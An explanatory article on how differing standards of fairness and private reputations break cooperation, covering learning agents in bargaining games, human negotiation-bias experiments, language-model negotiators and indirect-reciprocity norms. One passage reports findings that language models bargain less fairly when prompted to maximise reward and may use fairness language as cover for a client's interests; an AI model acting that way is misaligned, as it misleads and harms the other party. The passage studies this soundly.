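A LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agent adjusts its behaviour by considering how this will change what the other agent learns. LOLA does not use a welfare function. The other method, amTFT(*w*), is a form of tit-for-tat. It trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function *w* and another to punish, and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The researchers trained some amTFT agents to maximise the sum of payoffs, and others to maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

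The agents played four games, two of them with an obvious way to cooperate:

| | Several fair ways to share? | Temptation to defect? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | No | Yes |
| **Coin Game** | No | Yes |
| **Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky** | Yes | No |
| **Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game** | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for picking up a coin of either colour, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The bargaining version has two kinds of coin. The players can collect the first kind only together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the second kind. The players' total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but an agent that also cares about equality will want the player who gains less from them to sometimes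 take a private coin.

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result. To avoid favouring one standard, they calculated the score with each welfare function used in that game and kept the highest. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly if they had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones. For example, two amTFT agents that both maximised the sum scored 0.82 in the bargaining Coin Game. When an agent that penalised inequality replaced the second player, the score was 0.12.

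Nobody gave the LOLA agents a standard of fairness in Bach or Stravinsky, but some training runs settled on one Pareto-optimal outcome and some on the other. Agents that had cooperated well with their training partners failed to cooperate with partners from other runs. A designer can therefore produce agents with incompatible standards without choosing any standard.

The amTFT agents failed in two ways. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat a partner's different choice as defection, but had no way to respond to it, so the mismatch continued. In the bargaining Coin Game, they classified some of their partners' fair-minded moves as defection and punished them.

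These are small programs in simple games, and the researchers made several choices that affect the scores. They discarded runs in which agents trained on the sum had learned the more equal outcome in Bach or Stravinsky, and runs in the bargaining Coin Game in which neither LOLA agent learned to collect coins well. Nearly all the remaining LOLA agents in that game favoured equality, so sorting them by welfare function made little difference. The amTFT agents also knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely do. The experiments show that a clash of standards can be enough to ruin cooperation, but give little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

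### Agents that can change their standard

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their example, amTFT(*W*), replaces the single welfare function with a set *W* of acceptable ones. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its set.
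3. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes as before.

The agent avoids punishing a partner who merely disagrees by checking for a different standard before it checks for defection. If Iris and Jonas both accept either day and pick again at random after every mismatch, each week they have an even chance of meeting. The probability that they still haven't met after five weeks is 1/32, or about 3%.

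The next table gives the scores of amTFT agents in the bargaining Coin Game. Each row is one player's standard of fairness, and each column is the other player's.

| | Sum only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The failed pairing scores 0.12. The score rises to 0.91 if the player who insisted on the sum accepts either standard, and to 0.69 if the other player does so instead. In Bach or Stravinsky, too, coordination failed only when the players' sets had no welfare function in common.

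Players with opposed standards did not always clash. When the two players swapped standards, the score was 0.92, probably because only the player who gains less from the shared coins has a reason to take private ones. If that player cares only about the sum, it never takes them, so its partner has nothing to punish.

Being flexible can put an agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following its partner's standard if the partner accepts only one. Suppose Iris and Jonas can each decide in advance whether to insist on their favourite day or accept either. Assume that if both are flexible, they settle on each day equally often.

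| | Jonas insists | Jonas is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Iris is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Jonas is flexible, Iris does better by insisting, since 4 is more than 3. If he insists, she does better by being flexible, since 2 is more than 0. The same is true for Jonas. The game therefore has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. Iris and Jonas get 4 and 1 if she insists and he is flexible, or 2 and 2 if he insists and she is flexible. These are the two outcomes they were originally arguing about, so they still have a bargaining problem, now over who should be flexible.

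Better programming can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose Iris has a Monday policy and Jonas a Thursday policy, and each is part of an equilibrium, so nobody could exploit it by deviating from that equilibrium. Iris's best reply to Jonas's policy is to go along with Thursday, which gets her 2, and Jonas's best reply to hers is to go along with Monday, which gets him 1. So when they use these policies against each other, Iris gets at most 2 and Jonas at most 1. They would get these payoffs by meeting on Monday in a third of the weeks, on Thursday in another third, and not at all in the rest. To do better, at least one of them has to be willing to give way, and then the other gains by holding out.

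### How people arrive at the standard that suits them

The researchers assigned most of these programs a standard of fairness, so those agents could not pick the one that benefited them most. People choose their own standards, and they often seem to prefer ones that favour them.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Messick and Sentis told participants that one person had worked 7 hours for $25, and asked what another person who had worked 10 hours should get. Equal pay would give the second person $25, and an equal hourly rate would give them about $35.71. Participants who had worked the 10 hours asked for $35.24 on average, close to the equal hourly rate. Those who had worked 7 hours thought $30.29 was fair, about halfway between the two principles.

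Everyone knew the hours and the pay, so this was probably a difference in criteria. But the criteria differed because people were in different positions. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes negotiations in which failing to agree led to a strike that harmed both sides. The size of the negotiators' biases about what was fair strongly predicted how long the strike lasted.

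A series of experiments on a traffic accident shows how this happens. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Two participants, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows that the other has read them. They have half an hour to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. If they fail, the plaintiff receives $30,560, the amount a real judge chose after reading the same material. Before negotiating, both predict the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and say what settlement would be fair. Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did.

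Pairs whose predictions were further apart were also less likely to settle. That alone doesn't show that biased predictions cause deadlock, because aggressive people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, tested this by varying when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the case, predicted the award and judged what was fair. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the researchers expected it to be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards.

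People who knew their role from the start reached deadlock more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely similar results. Autor adds that when people learned their role no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in the parties' perceptions, as one would expect if the timing biases how people read the case. When deadlock sent a case to the judge, each side owed $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff kept only $5,560 of the award and the defendant paid $55,560 in all.

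In real disputes, it is rarely possible to wait before telling people which side they are on, so Babcock and colleagues tried a more practical approach. In a study of 49 pairs of business students, they asked half of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Usual instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average** | $21,783 | $4,676 |
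| **Pairs that failed to settle** | 35% | 4% |
| **Average legal costs** | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Simply telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected the other side to be biased but believed they were immune.

The result in the table comes from a small group of students. Their instructions warned that the judge's ruling often surprises disputants, so some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that later researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers working on real cases. Those researchers suggested that people with more at stake may resist such prompts more strongly.

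Stark and Milyavsky's experiment helps separate mistakes about facts from differences over fairness. They assigned 468 law students to one side of a simulated injury case and asked half to list its weaknesses. This reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, but the bias in what they considered a fair settlement persisted. A prediction can be wrong, and a lawyer who sees the weak points in an injured client's case has good reason to lower it. But the same lawyer can accept that the judge will probably award $30,000 and still think the client deserves more.

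Even so, a disagreement can persist without being principled. If Iris defends the highest total on Monday, she should still defend it when it falls on Jonas's day. If she switches to equal shares instead, her real criterion seems to be whatever benefits her. The participants could have failed this test without noticing, since each saw the case from only one side.

People can also favour themselves when they choose a baseline. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other school districts were comparable to their own, since pay in those districts could serve as a measure of what was fair. They found evidence of the same self-serving bias. Autor points out that negotiators may have named districts strategically, without believing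 they were the best comparison. Since this wasn't an experiment, other differences between the disputes could also have affected the results.

### Language models as negotiators

The 2021 programs could switch between standards on a fixed list, but they couldn't discuss which standard to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might deliberate about the principles themselves. Language models can at least take part in that discussion, because they can give reasons for an offer.

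*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) sets up negotiations of this kind over scarce resources in a hospital emergency department. No allocation in the scenario is best by every principle. Two language-model agents negotiate for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, each agent proposes how to divide the resources among patients and justifies the proposal by a principle. The researchers give one agent an ethical framework, and in some versions also let it consult policy documents. For comparison, they run negotiations in which neither agent has a framework.

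Suppose a hospital has one bed and two patients. The first has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed and 40% without it. The second has a 40% chance with it and 10% without it.

| | First patient gets the bed | Second patient gets the bed |
|---|---|---|
| **First patient's chance of survival** | 90% | 40% |
| **Second patient's chance of survival** | 10% | 40% |
| **Expected number of survivors** | 1.0 | 0.8 |
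| **Lowest chance of survival** | 10% | 40% |

An agent that wants to save the most lives will give the bed to the first patient, and one that prioritises the worst-off will give it to the second. Neither agent needs the bed, so neither has the plaintiff's motive for reading the evidence in its own favour. But the patients have to live with the outcome, and the agents' agreement doesn't show that it is fair to the patients. The researchers separately evaluate whether the final allocations are fair, which again requires a standard of fairness.

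In commercial negotiations, a model's standard of fairness may depend on its training and instructions. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises several studies that support this. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that any fairness language models show in bargaining comes from pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text, and that nothing explicitly guarantees it. Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi found that models violated fairness more when prompts aggressively told them to maximise their reward. Having a third party enforce norms only partly reduced the problem. In Deal or No Deal, an earlier negotiation task, training agents to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, though other researchers later nearly restored it by changing the order of training.

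These findings suggest that the same model could bargain fairly for one client and ruthlessly for another, depending on the prompt. They also make it harder to interpret a deadlock between two models. The models might hold different principles, or one might be using the language of fairness to defend its client's interests. Researchers could check by having the models swap sides, since a model that really applies a principle should accept the terms it offered the other side before the swap.

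*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* draws the stronger conclusion that training alone can't reliably make negotiators comply with norms. It proposes a mechanism that enforces constraints during negotiation, whatever the system's training rewarded. This would help if a model kept abandoning a standard that both clients had accepted, but the clients would still have to agree on the constraints. If Iris's negotiator may accept only the day with the highest total, and Jonas's only the day with the highest minimum, neither client will get a threshing machine, even if the constraints are enforced perfectly.

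## How private opinions of the same agent drift apart

Agents that share a standard can still disagree about a helper if they hold different opinions of the agent who was helped. So a mistake about one agent can spread to opinions of agents who weren't involved in it.

### Four ways to judge a donor

Most models of this process repeat the donation game, with a randomly chosen donor and recipient in each round. Agents can only think of each other as "good" or "bad", and donors usually help recipients they think are good and refuse those they think are bad. Onlookers then use an assessment rule to update their opinion of the donor.

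*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four common assessment rules. Under all four, helping a good recipient makes a donor good and refusing one makes a donor bad. The rules differ only in how they judge donors who help or refuse bad recipients.

| | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image Scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
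| **Simple Standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern Judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Marta, who condemned Jonas for refusing to help Iris, uses Image Scoring. Viktor, who excused him because Iris takes help and gives none, could be using either Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Marta could find out which by asking him about a neighbour who helped Iris anyway. That neighbour is good under Simple Standing but bad under Stern Judging, for helping someone who didn't deserve it.

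Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, so one list of reputations is enough. Under private assessment, *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) points out, a researcher also needs to know who holds each opinion. Researchers usually record this in a table called an image matrix, which Murase and Hilbe (2024) describe in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. Each row holds one agent's opinions of all the others, and each column holds everyone's opinions of one agent. If a column contains both "good" and "bad", agents disagree about the agent it describes.

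### Following one mistake

Suppose Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana all use Stern Judging and all consider one another good, except that Dana misread one of Bob's actions and now thinks he is bad. Everyone sees every later action, and nobody makes another mistake.

Alice helps Bob. Charlie thinks Bob is good, so he calls Alice good. Dana thinks Alice has helped a bad person, so she calls Alice bad. Later Alice asks Dana for help, and Dana refuses. Dana considers the refusal justified, but Charlie thinks Dana has turned away a good person and calls her bad. Alice and Bob agree with him. The image matrix now looks like this:

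| Opinion held by | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | – | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Bob** | Good | – | Good | Bad |
| **Charlie** | Good | Good | – | Bad |
| **Dana** | Bad | Bad | Good | – |

One bad opinion has become five. If Charlie is the next donor, Dana will call him bad whoever he meets, because he will either help Alice or Bob, whom Dana thinks bad, or refuse to help Dana, who thinks well of herself. After that, Dana thinks the other three are bad, and they think the same of her. Neither side can improve the other's opinion of it, because the other three help only each other and Dana helps nobody.

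The group can also recover. If Alice is the next donor and meets Charlie, she helps him. Dana still thinks well of Charlie, so she calls Alice good again.

Under Simple Standing, Charlie and Dana agree about Alice if she helps Bob, because helping is good whoever receives it. Dana's mistake then affects only her opinion of Bob, and she will correct it when she sees him help somebody. But if Alice refuses to help Bob, Charlie considers her bad and Dana considers her good. Under Image Scoring, they agree about Alice whatever she does.

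| | Alice helps Bob | Alice refuses Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Image Scoring** | Both call her good | Both call her bad |
| **Simple Standing** | Both call her good | Charlie: bad. Dana: good |
| **Shunning** | Charlie: good. Dana: bad | Both call her bad |
| **Stern Judging** | Charlie: good. Dana: bad | Charlie: bad. Dana: good |

Stern Judging turns a disagreement about the recipient into a disagreement about the donor every time. If donors help only those they think good, an onlooker using this rule calls a donor good exactly when the two of them share an opinion of the recipient. Suppose 90% of all opinions are good, and that agents' opinions are independent of one another. A donor and an onlooker then share an opinion of a random recipient with probability

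0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

so after a round of fresh judgements only 82% of opinions are good. If opinions stay independent, further rounds lower the share to 70%, 58%, 51% and then 50%, where it stays. Each opinion is now as good as a coin toss, although nobody has made a new mistake.

Opinions are independent in this way when only one randomly chosen onlooker sees each interaction. Murase and Hilbe give an equation for this case that works for any of the four rules. If onlookers reach the wrong verdict 5% of the time, the share of good opinions settles at about 81% under Simple Standing, 50% under Stern Judging and Image Scoring, and 5% under Shunning. Two agents using Shunning will agree about a third agent roughly 90% of the time, but mostly because they both think it is bad, so agents can agree widely while hardly cooperating.

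### Which mistakes cause disagreement

Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, distinguish three kinds of mistake:

- In a perception error, an onlooker mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help.
- In an assessment error, an onlooker remembers a donor as good when the rule makes the donor bad, or the reverse.
- In a behavioural error, also called an execution error, a donor means to help but doesn't, or means to refuse but helps.

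Perception and assessment errors cause disagreement when each onlooker makes them separately. If Bob helps Alice and only Dana thinks he refused, only Dana lowers her opinion of him.

An execution error does not divide onlookers who agreed beforehand. If Bob means to help Alice but forgets, everyone sees the same refusal. Charlie and Dana both think well of Alice, so they both call Bob bad, though he may not deserve it. An execution error can still spread an existing disagreement. In the Simple Standing example, Alice thinks well of Bob, so she would refuse him only by accident, and that accident would divide Charlie and Dana.

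A perception error also does no harm when both actions lead to the same verdict, whereas an assessment error always changes the verdict. Under Simple Standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient is judged good whether they cooperate or defect, so an onlooker who misreads the action still reaches the same verdict.

Agents can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, if some miss an interaction that others see. Public assessment removes all these sources of disagreement because one observer judges the donor and everyone adopts the verdict. Everyone therefore shares any mistake the observer makes.

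### The leading eight

Simple Standing and Stern Judging are two of the strategies that researchers call the leading eight. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified all eight by searching all the rules that judge a donor by the donor's action, the donor's current reputation and the recipient's reputation. Under public assessment, a population that adopts any one of the eight cooperates almost all the time, and no rare alternative strategy can invade it.

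Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, summarise what the eight have in common. Good agents help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. Image Scoring and Shunning fail the third condition.

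The eight differ in how they treat three other situations, and between them they cover every possible combination of verdicts.

| | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 (Standing)** | Good | Good | Bad |
| **L2 (Consistent Standing)** | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **L3 (Simple Standing)** | Good | Good | Good |
| **L4** | Good | Bad | Good |
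| **L5** | Bad | Good | Good |
| **L6 (Stern Judging)** | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **L7 (Staying)** | Good | Bad | Bad |
| **L8 (Judging)** | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested how the eight strategies perform when agents keep their own opinions. They first simulated groups of 90 agents. A third followed one of the eight, a third always helped, and a third never did. The donor and the recipient always learned what the donor had done, and each other agent had a 90% chance of learning it. Anyone who learned of an action misperceived it 5% of the time. The researchers ran two million interactions for each strategy and recorded what its followers thought of everyone.

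They then let agents switch among three strategies: one of the leading eight, always helping, and never helping. The population had 50 agents, and each act of helping took 1 from the donor's payoff and added 5 to the recipient's. Agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs and, on rare occasions, tried a strategy at random. The last column of the next table shows the share of time agents followed the leading-eight strategy.

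| | Followers who think well of each other | Followers who think well of agents that never help | Share of time agents followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 (Standing)** | 88.4% | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| **L2 (Consistent Standing)** | 56.8% | 10.1% | 89.1% |
| **L3 (Simple Standing)** | 89.8% | 30.8% | 0.5% |
| **L4** | 87.4% | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| **L5** | 65.4% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
| **L6 (Stern Judging)** | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
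| **L7 (Staying)** | 86.4% | 5.0% | 24.4% |
| **L8 (Judging)** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Two verdicts in the earlier table explain most of these results. The first is on a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7 the donor stays good, and followers think well of each other more than 86% of the time. Under the other four the donor becomes bad, as Alice did in Dana's eyes, and the figure is 65% or lower. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also identifies this verdict as the key factor in how quickly a population recovers from a disagreement.

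The second concerns a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, this makes the donor good. Two agents that never help can therefore improve their reputations by refusing each other, and this becomes easier as their numbers grow. Once such agents had taken over, these four strategies had almost no chance of coming back.

L1 and L7 did better, but they repeatedly declined and recovered. Agents that always helped had better reputations than L1's followers (96.7% good against 88.4%) because they never refused anyone. This let them spread, but they also helped agents that never helped back. The agents that never helped then took over, until L1 or L7 eventually returned.

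L2 did best against its competitors, but its followers so often thought badly of each other that the average cooperation rate with L2 rarely exceeded 65%. L8's 50% is misleading, because its followers thought everyone was bad and so behaved just like agents that never help. Hilbe and colleagues repeated the simulations with other benefits, error rates and chances of observation. Five of the eight strategies sustained no cooperation, and cooperation with the other three typically stayed below 70%.

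### Why a small error rate does so much damage

Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake, as in Alice's group. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, everyone always ends up thinking well of everyone again. Under Stern Judging and L8, a population of *N* agents splits permanently with probability 1/*N*, which is 25% for Alice's group of four and 2% for a population of 50.

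Slow recovery helps explain why Stern Judging did so badly in the simulations, since a 2% risk alone seems too small to account for it. A population of 50 takes about 175 rounds on average to recover under Stern Judging, compared with 49 to 57 under L1 or L3. With a 90% chance of observation, about 45 of the 50 agents learn of each action, and 5% of them misperceive it. That averages more than two new mistakes per round, so the population never gets close to 175 rounds without one.

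Disagreements multiply even under L1. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, note that L1's followers think each other bad 11.6% of the time with a 5% error rate, but never without errors. The errors alone can't account for so many bad opinions, so the rest must come from further disagreements that the errors set off.

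Schmid and colleagues tried to fix this with forgiveness. Whenever a donor counted as bad under L1, the onlooker still had a 5% chance of calling the donor good. This made matters slightly worse. Followers now thought each other bad 12.5% of the time, and 13.9% of the time they thought well of agents that never helped, up from 7.5%. Forgiveness that agents don't coordinate works much like another source of error. Suppose Dana forgives a cheat and Charlie doesn't. When Charlie refuses to help the cheat, Dana thinks he has turned away a good person and calls him bad.

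The agents in these simulations rely entirely on what they see for themselves and never share their opinions. Real people gossip, which could correct some mistakes before they spread, so the simulations may exaggerate how much people disagree in a village where everyone talks.

### Careful and careless agents

Hilbe and colleagues' agents were all equally likely to make mistakes. In Le and Baek's simulations, each of 100 agents had its own probability of making an assessment error, from 0 to 50%. An agent at 50% in effect judged at random. All the agents followed the same leading-eight strategy and saw every interaction.

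Under L1 to L5, careless agents tended to think worse of others than careful agents did. For Simple Standing, Le and Baek estimate that an agent with error probability σ thinks well of the others a proportion

(3 − 2σ) / 4

of the time. An agent that never errs thinks well of others 75% of the time, and one that errs half the time does so 50% of the time. L8 has the opposite effect. By their formula, an agent that never errs thinks well of nobody, while the proportion rises to 40% for an error probability of one quarter and 50% for one half. Under Stern Judging and L7, carelessness makes no difference to how well an agent thinks of others. The simulations agreed well with these predictions.

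Mistakes can therefore push opinions in a consistent direction. Someone comparing a careful agent with a careless one under Simple Standing might conclude that the careless one has stricter standards, when both use the same criterion and differ only in how reliably they apply it.

Carelessness affected an agent's opinions of others more than their opinions of that agent. Under L8, careless agents judged others more favorably than the rule prescribes, so they helped more often but received hardly any more help in return. As a result, payoffs fell most clearly with carelessness under L8. Le and Baek suggest that this may give L8 an advantage in populations whose members differ in reliability.

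This is a doubtful advantage if the aim is to sustain cooperation. A careful follower of L8 does well mainly by thinking badly of others and refusing to help them, so the strategy penalises carelessness by making it worse to help. The agents in these simulations also erred far more often than Hilbe and colleagues' agents, averaging an error rate of about 25% when the rates were spread evenly over the range.

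Execution errors had a more predictable effect. Agents that often failed to do what they intended tended to have lower payoffs under six of the eight strategies. The exceptions were Stern Judging, under which reputations are random anyway, and L8, under which everyone eventually gets a bad reputation.

### Judging only what the donor did

Image Scoring avoids most of these disagreements because onlookers ignore the recipient's reputation. Suppose 20 onlookers watch Alice help Bob, and each has a 5% chance of misperceiving it. About 19 will call her good, whatever they think of Bob. Under Stern Judging, if 12 onlookers think Bob is good and 8 think he is bad, only about 12 will call Alice good. Krellner and Han point out that helping also produces agreement under rules like Simple Standing, because onlookers approve of it whatever they think of the recipient.

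But because Marta's rule ignores the recipient, it also gives donors bad reputations for justified refusals, so bad reputations spread. Everyone can end up agreeing about everyone's reputation while nobody gets any help. Under Simple Standing, a donor who refuses to help someone everybody thinks is bad stays good.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that Image Scoring can't distinguish a donor who refuses a bad recipient as punishment from one who exploits a good recipient. Schmid and colleagues describe the resulting conflict, in which donors are supposed to refuse people with bad reputations but get bad reputations themselves for doing so. A donor who expects to need help later may prefer to help even someone who never helps anyone, and that person then has little reason to change.

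Even rare mistakes gradually undermine cooperation under Image Scoring. Suppose a share *h* of opinions are good, and onlookers reach the wrong verdict with probability *e*. A donor helps if they think the recipient is good, which also happens with probability *h*, so the share of good opinions after the next round of judgements is

(1 − *e*)*h* + *e*(1 − *h*)

If everyone starts out good and *e* is 5%, the share who are good falls to 95%, then 90.5%, and eventually to 50%. Each mistaken bad opinion can lead to a refusal, which makes another donor bad. Public assessment doesn't prevent this, because the calculation is the same whether or not onlookers agree. Execution errors cause similar trouble: according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, theoretical studies found that Image Scoring can't keep cooperation stable when donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

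People don't clearly favour one side of this trade-off. Glynatsi and colleagues report that human behaviour mostly fits the principles behind the leading eight, but that the evidence is mixed on whether people accept justified punishment as justified. Marta could compromise by adopting Simple Standing and considering Iris's past only when somebody refused to help Iris. If Viktor used the same rule, he and Marta would agree about anyone who helped Iris. They could still disagree about Jonas if their opinions of Iris differed.

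## What brings opinions together and when that sustains cooperation

Agreement between onlookers such as Marta and Viktor also affects how donors behave. Murase and Hilbe show that whether agents benefit from acting on reputations depends on how closely their opinions match.

Two numbers summarize the opinions in a population. The first, *h*, is the share of all opinions that are good. The second, h_G, is the probability that Alice thinks well of Bob, given that Charlie does. Suppose *h* is 0.8. If Alice's and Charlie's opinions of Bob are independent, h_G is also 0.8. If everyone reads reputations from one public list, h_G is 1. Two randomly chosen agents disagree about a third with probability 2*h*(1 − h_G), which is 32% when opinions are independent and 16% when h_G is 0.9.

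Agents can agree often and still have a low h_G. Followers of Shunning mostly agree, because they think badly of nearly everyone. But with 5% errors their h_G is only 5%, since when one agent does think well of someone, another is no more likely than usual to share that opinion.

### When opinions are independent

Opinions are independent when a single randomly chosen onlooker sees each interaction. Suppose donors help only recipients they think are good, and onlookers judge wrongly 2% of the time. The donor and the onlooker each think well of the recipient with probability *h*, so there are four possible combinations of their opinions.

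| Donor thinks recipient is | Onlooker thinks recipient is | Probability | Good verdict, Simple Standing | Good verdict, Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Good | *h*² | 98% | 98% |
| **Good** | Bad | *h*(1 − *h*) | 98% | 2% |
| **Bad** | Good | *h*(1 − *h*) | 2% | 2% |
| **Bad** | Bad | (1 − *h*)² | 98% | 98% |

Once opinions have settled, the share of good verdicts must equal *h*. Under Simple Standing, this means

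*h* = 0.98 − 0.96*h*(1 − *h*)

and the solution is 0.875. Under Stern Judging, *h* is 0.5, as it was with 5% errors.

Now suppose a newcomer joins and helps some share *x* of the recipients it meets. Helping costs it *c* each time but may earn it a good reputation, which is worth *b* when it next needs help. Let Δ_G be how much helping, compared with refusing, raises its chance of a good verdict when the onlooker thinks well of the recipient, and let Δ_B be the same when the onlooker thinks badly of the recipient. The expected return on cooperating is

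P_b = *h*Δ_G + (1 − *h*)Δ_B

and the newcomer's payoff is (*b*P_b − *c*)*x* plus an amount that does not depend on *x*. This is a straight line in *x*, so the newcomer does best by helping everyone if *b*P_b is greater than *c*, and by helping nobody if it is smaller.

| | Δ_G | Δ_B | *h* | P_b | Helping everyone pays best if *b*/*c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image Scoring** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
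| **Simple Standing** | 0.96 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| **Shunning** | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51 |
| **Stern Judging** | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

Under Stern Judging, helping is as likely to hurt a donor's reputation as to improve it, so a donor does best by refusing everyone, however large the benefit. Under Simple Standing, helping improves a donor's reputation often enough that a donor usually does best by helping everyone. Neither rule gives donors an incentive to help the good and refuse the bad, although both rules depend on donors doing so.

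To see why, suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Her reputation depends on Charlie's opinion of Bob, so she could help Bob only when Charlie thinks well of him if she knew that opinion. But she knows only her own, and when opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's from it. Refusing Bob is therefore just as risky when she thinks he is bad as when she thinks he is good, and to Charlie she appears to help at random.

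### How far the proof reaches

Murase and Hilbe's proof covers populations in which the residents all use one strategy and a few newcomers use another. The newcomers' strategy can be arbitrarily complex, because the residents see only the newcomers' actions. The result still holds if agents use more than two grades of reputation or also consider the donor's own standing. In simulations with 100 agents, the residents' willingness to help a newcomer increased linearly with the newcomer's willingness to help them, as the equations predict.

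In the one borderline case, *b*P_b exactly equals *c*. A rule called Generous Scoring achieves this by having onlookers judge every helper good and forgive a fixed share of refusals. If *b* is 5 times *c* and onlookers err 2% of the time, they must forgive about 79% of refusals. Every strategy then earns the same, so donors neither gain nor lose by following their opinions, and any other strategy can spread by chance.

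Chance is a problem under other rules too. Residents using Simple Standing help about 87.5% of the time. An agent that ignores reputations and helps a random 87.5% of recipients is just as popular as the residents and earns just as much, so nothing stops such agents from becoming more common, even after they are no longer rare.

The proof does not rule out stable mixtures of several strategies. Earlier studies found that followers of Simple Standing and agents that always help can coexist and together keep out agents that never help. Murase and Hilbe say that nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive a wider range of newcomers, such as agents that help at random. They also note that cooperation might survive independent opinions if something else supports it, such as the division of the population into groups.

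### When opinions are correlated

If opinions are correlated, Alice's opinion of Bob gives her some evidence about Charlie's. When she thinks well of Bob, Charlie agrees with probability h_G. When she thinks badly of Bob, Charlie still thinks well of him with a lower probability, h_B. The two probabilities are linked, because Alice is as likely to be the one with the better opinion as Charlie is:

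*h*(1 − h_G) = (1 − *h*)h_B

For Alice to do best by following her opinions, helping must pay when she thinks Bob is good:

*b*[h_GΔ_G + (1 − h_G)Δ_B] > *c*

and must not pay when she thinks he is bad:

*b*[h_BΔ_G + (1 − h_B)Δ_B] < *c*

If opinions are independent, h_G and h_B both equal *h*, so the left-hand sides are the same and the conditions contradict each other. The further apart h_G and h_B are, the more room there is to satisfy both conditions. The next table shows the values of *b*/*c* that satisfy both, again with 2% errors.

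| h_G | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Does not occur | None |
| **0.6** | Does not occur | Above 5.21 |
| **0.9** | 1.16 to 1.23 | Above 1.30 |
| **0.98** | 1.06 to 2.08 | Above 1.09 |
| **1** | Above 1.04 | Above 1.04 |

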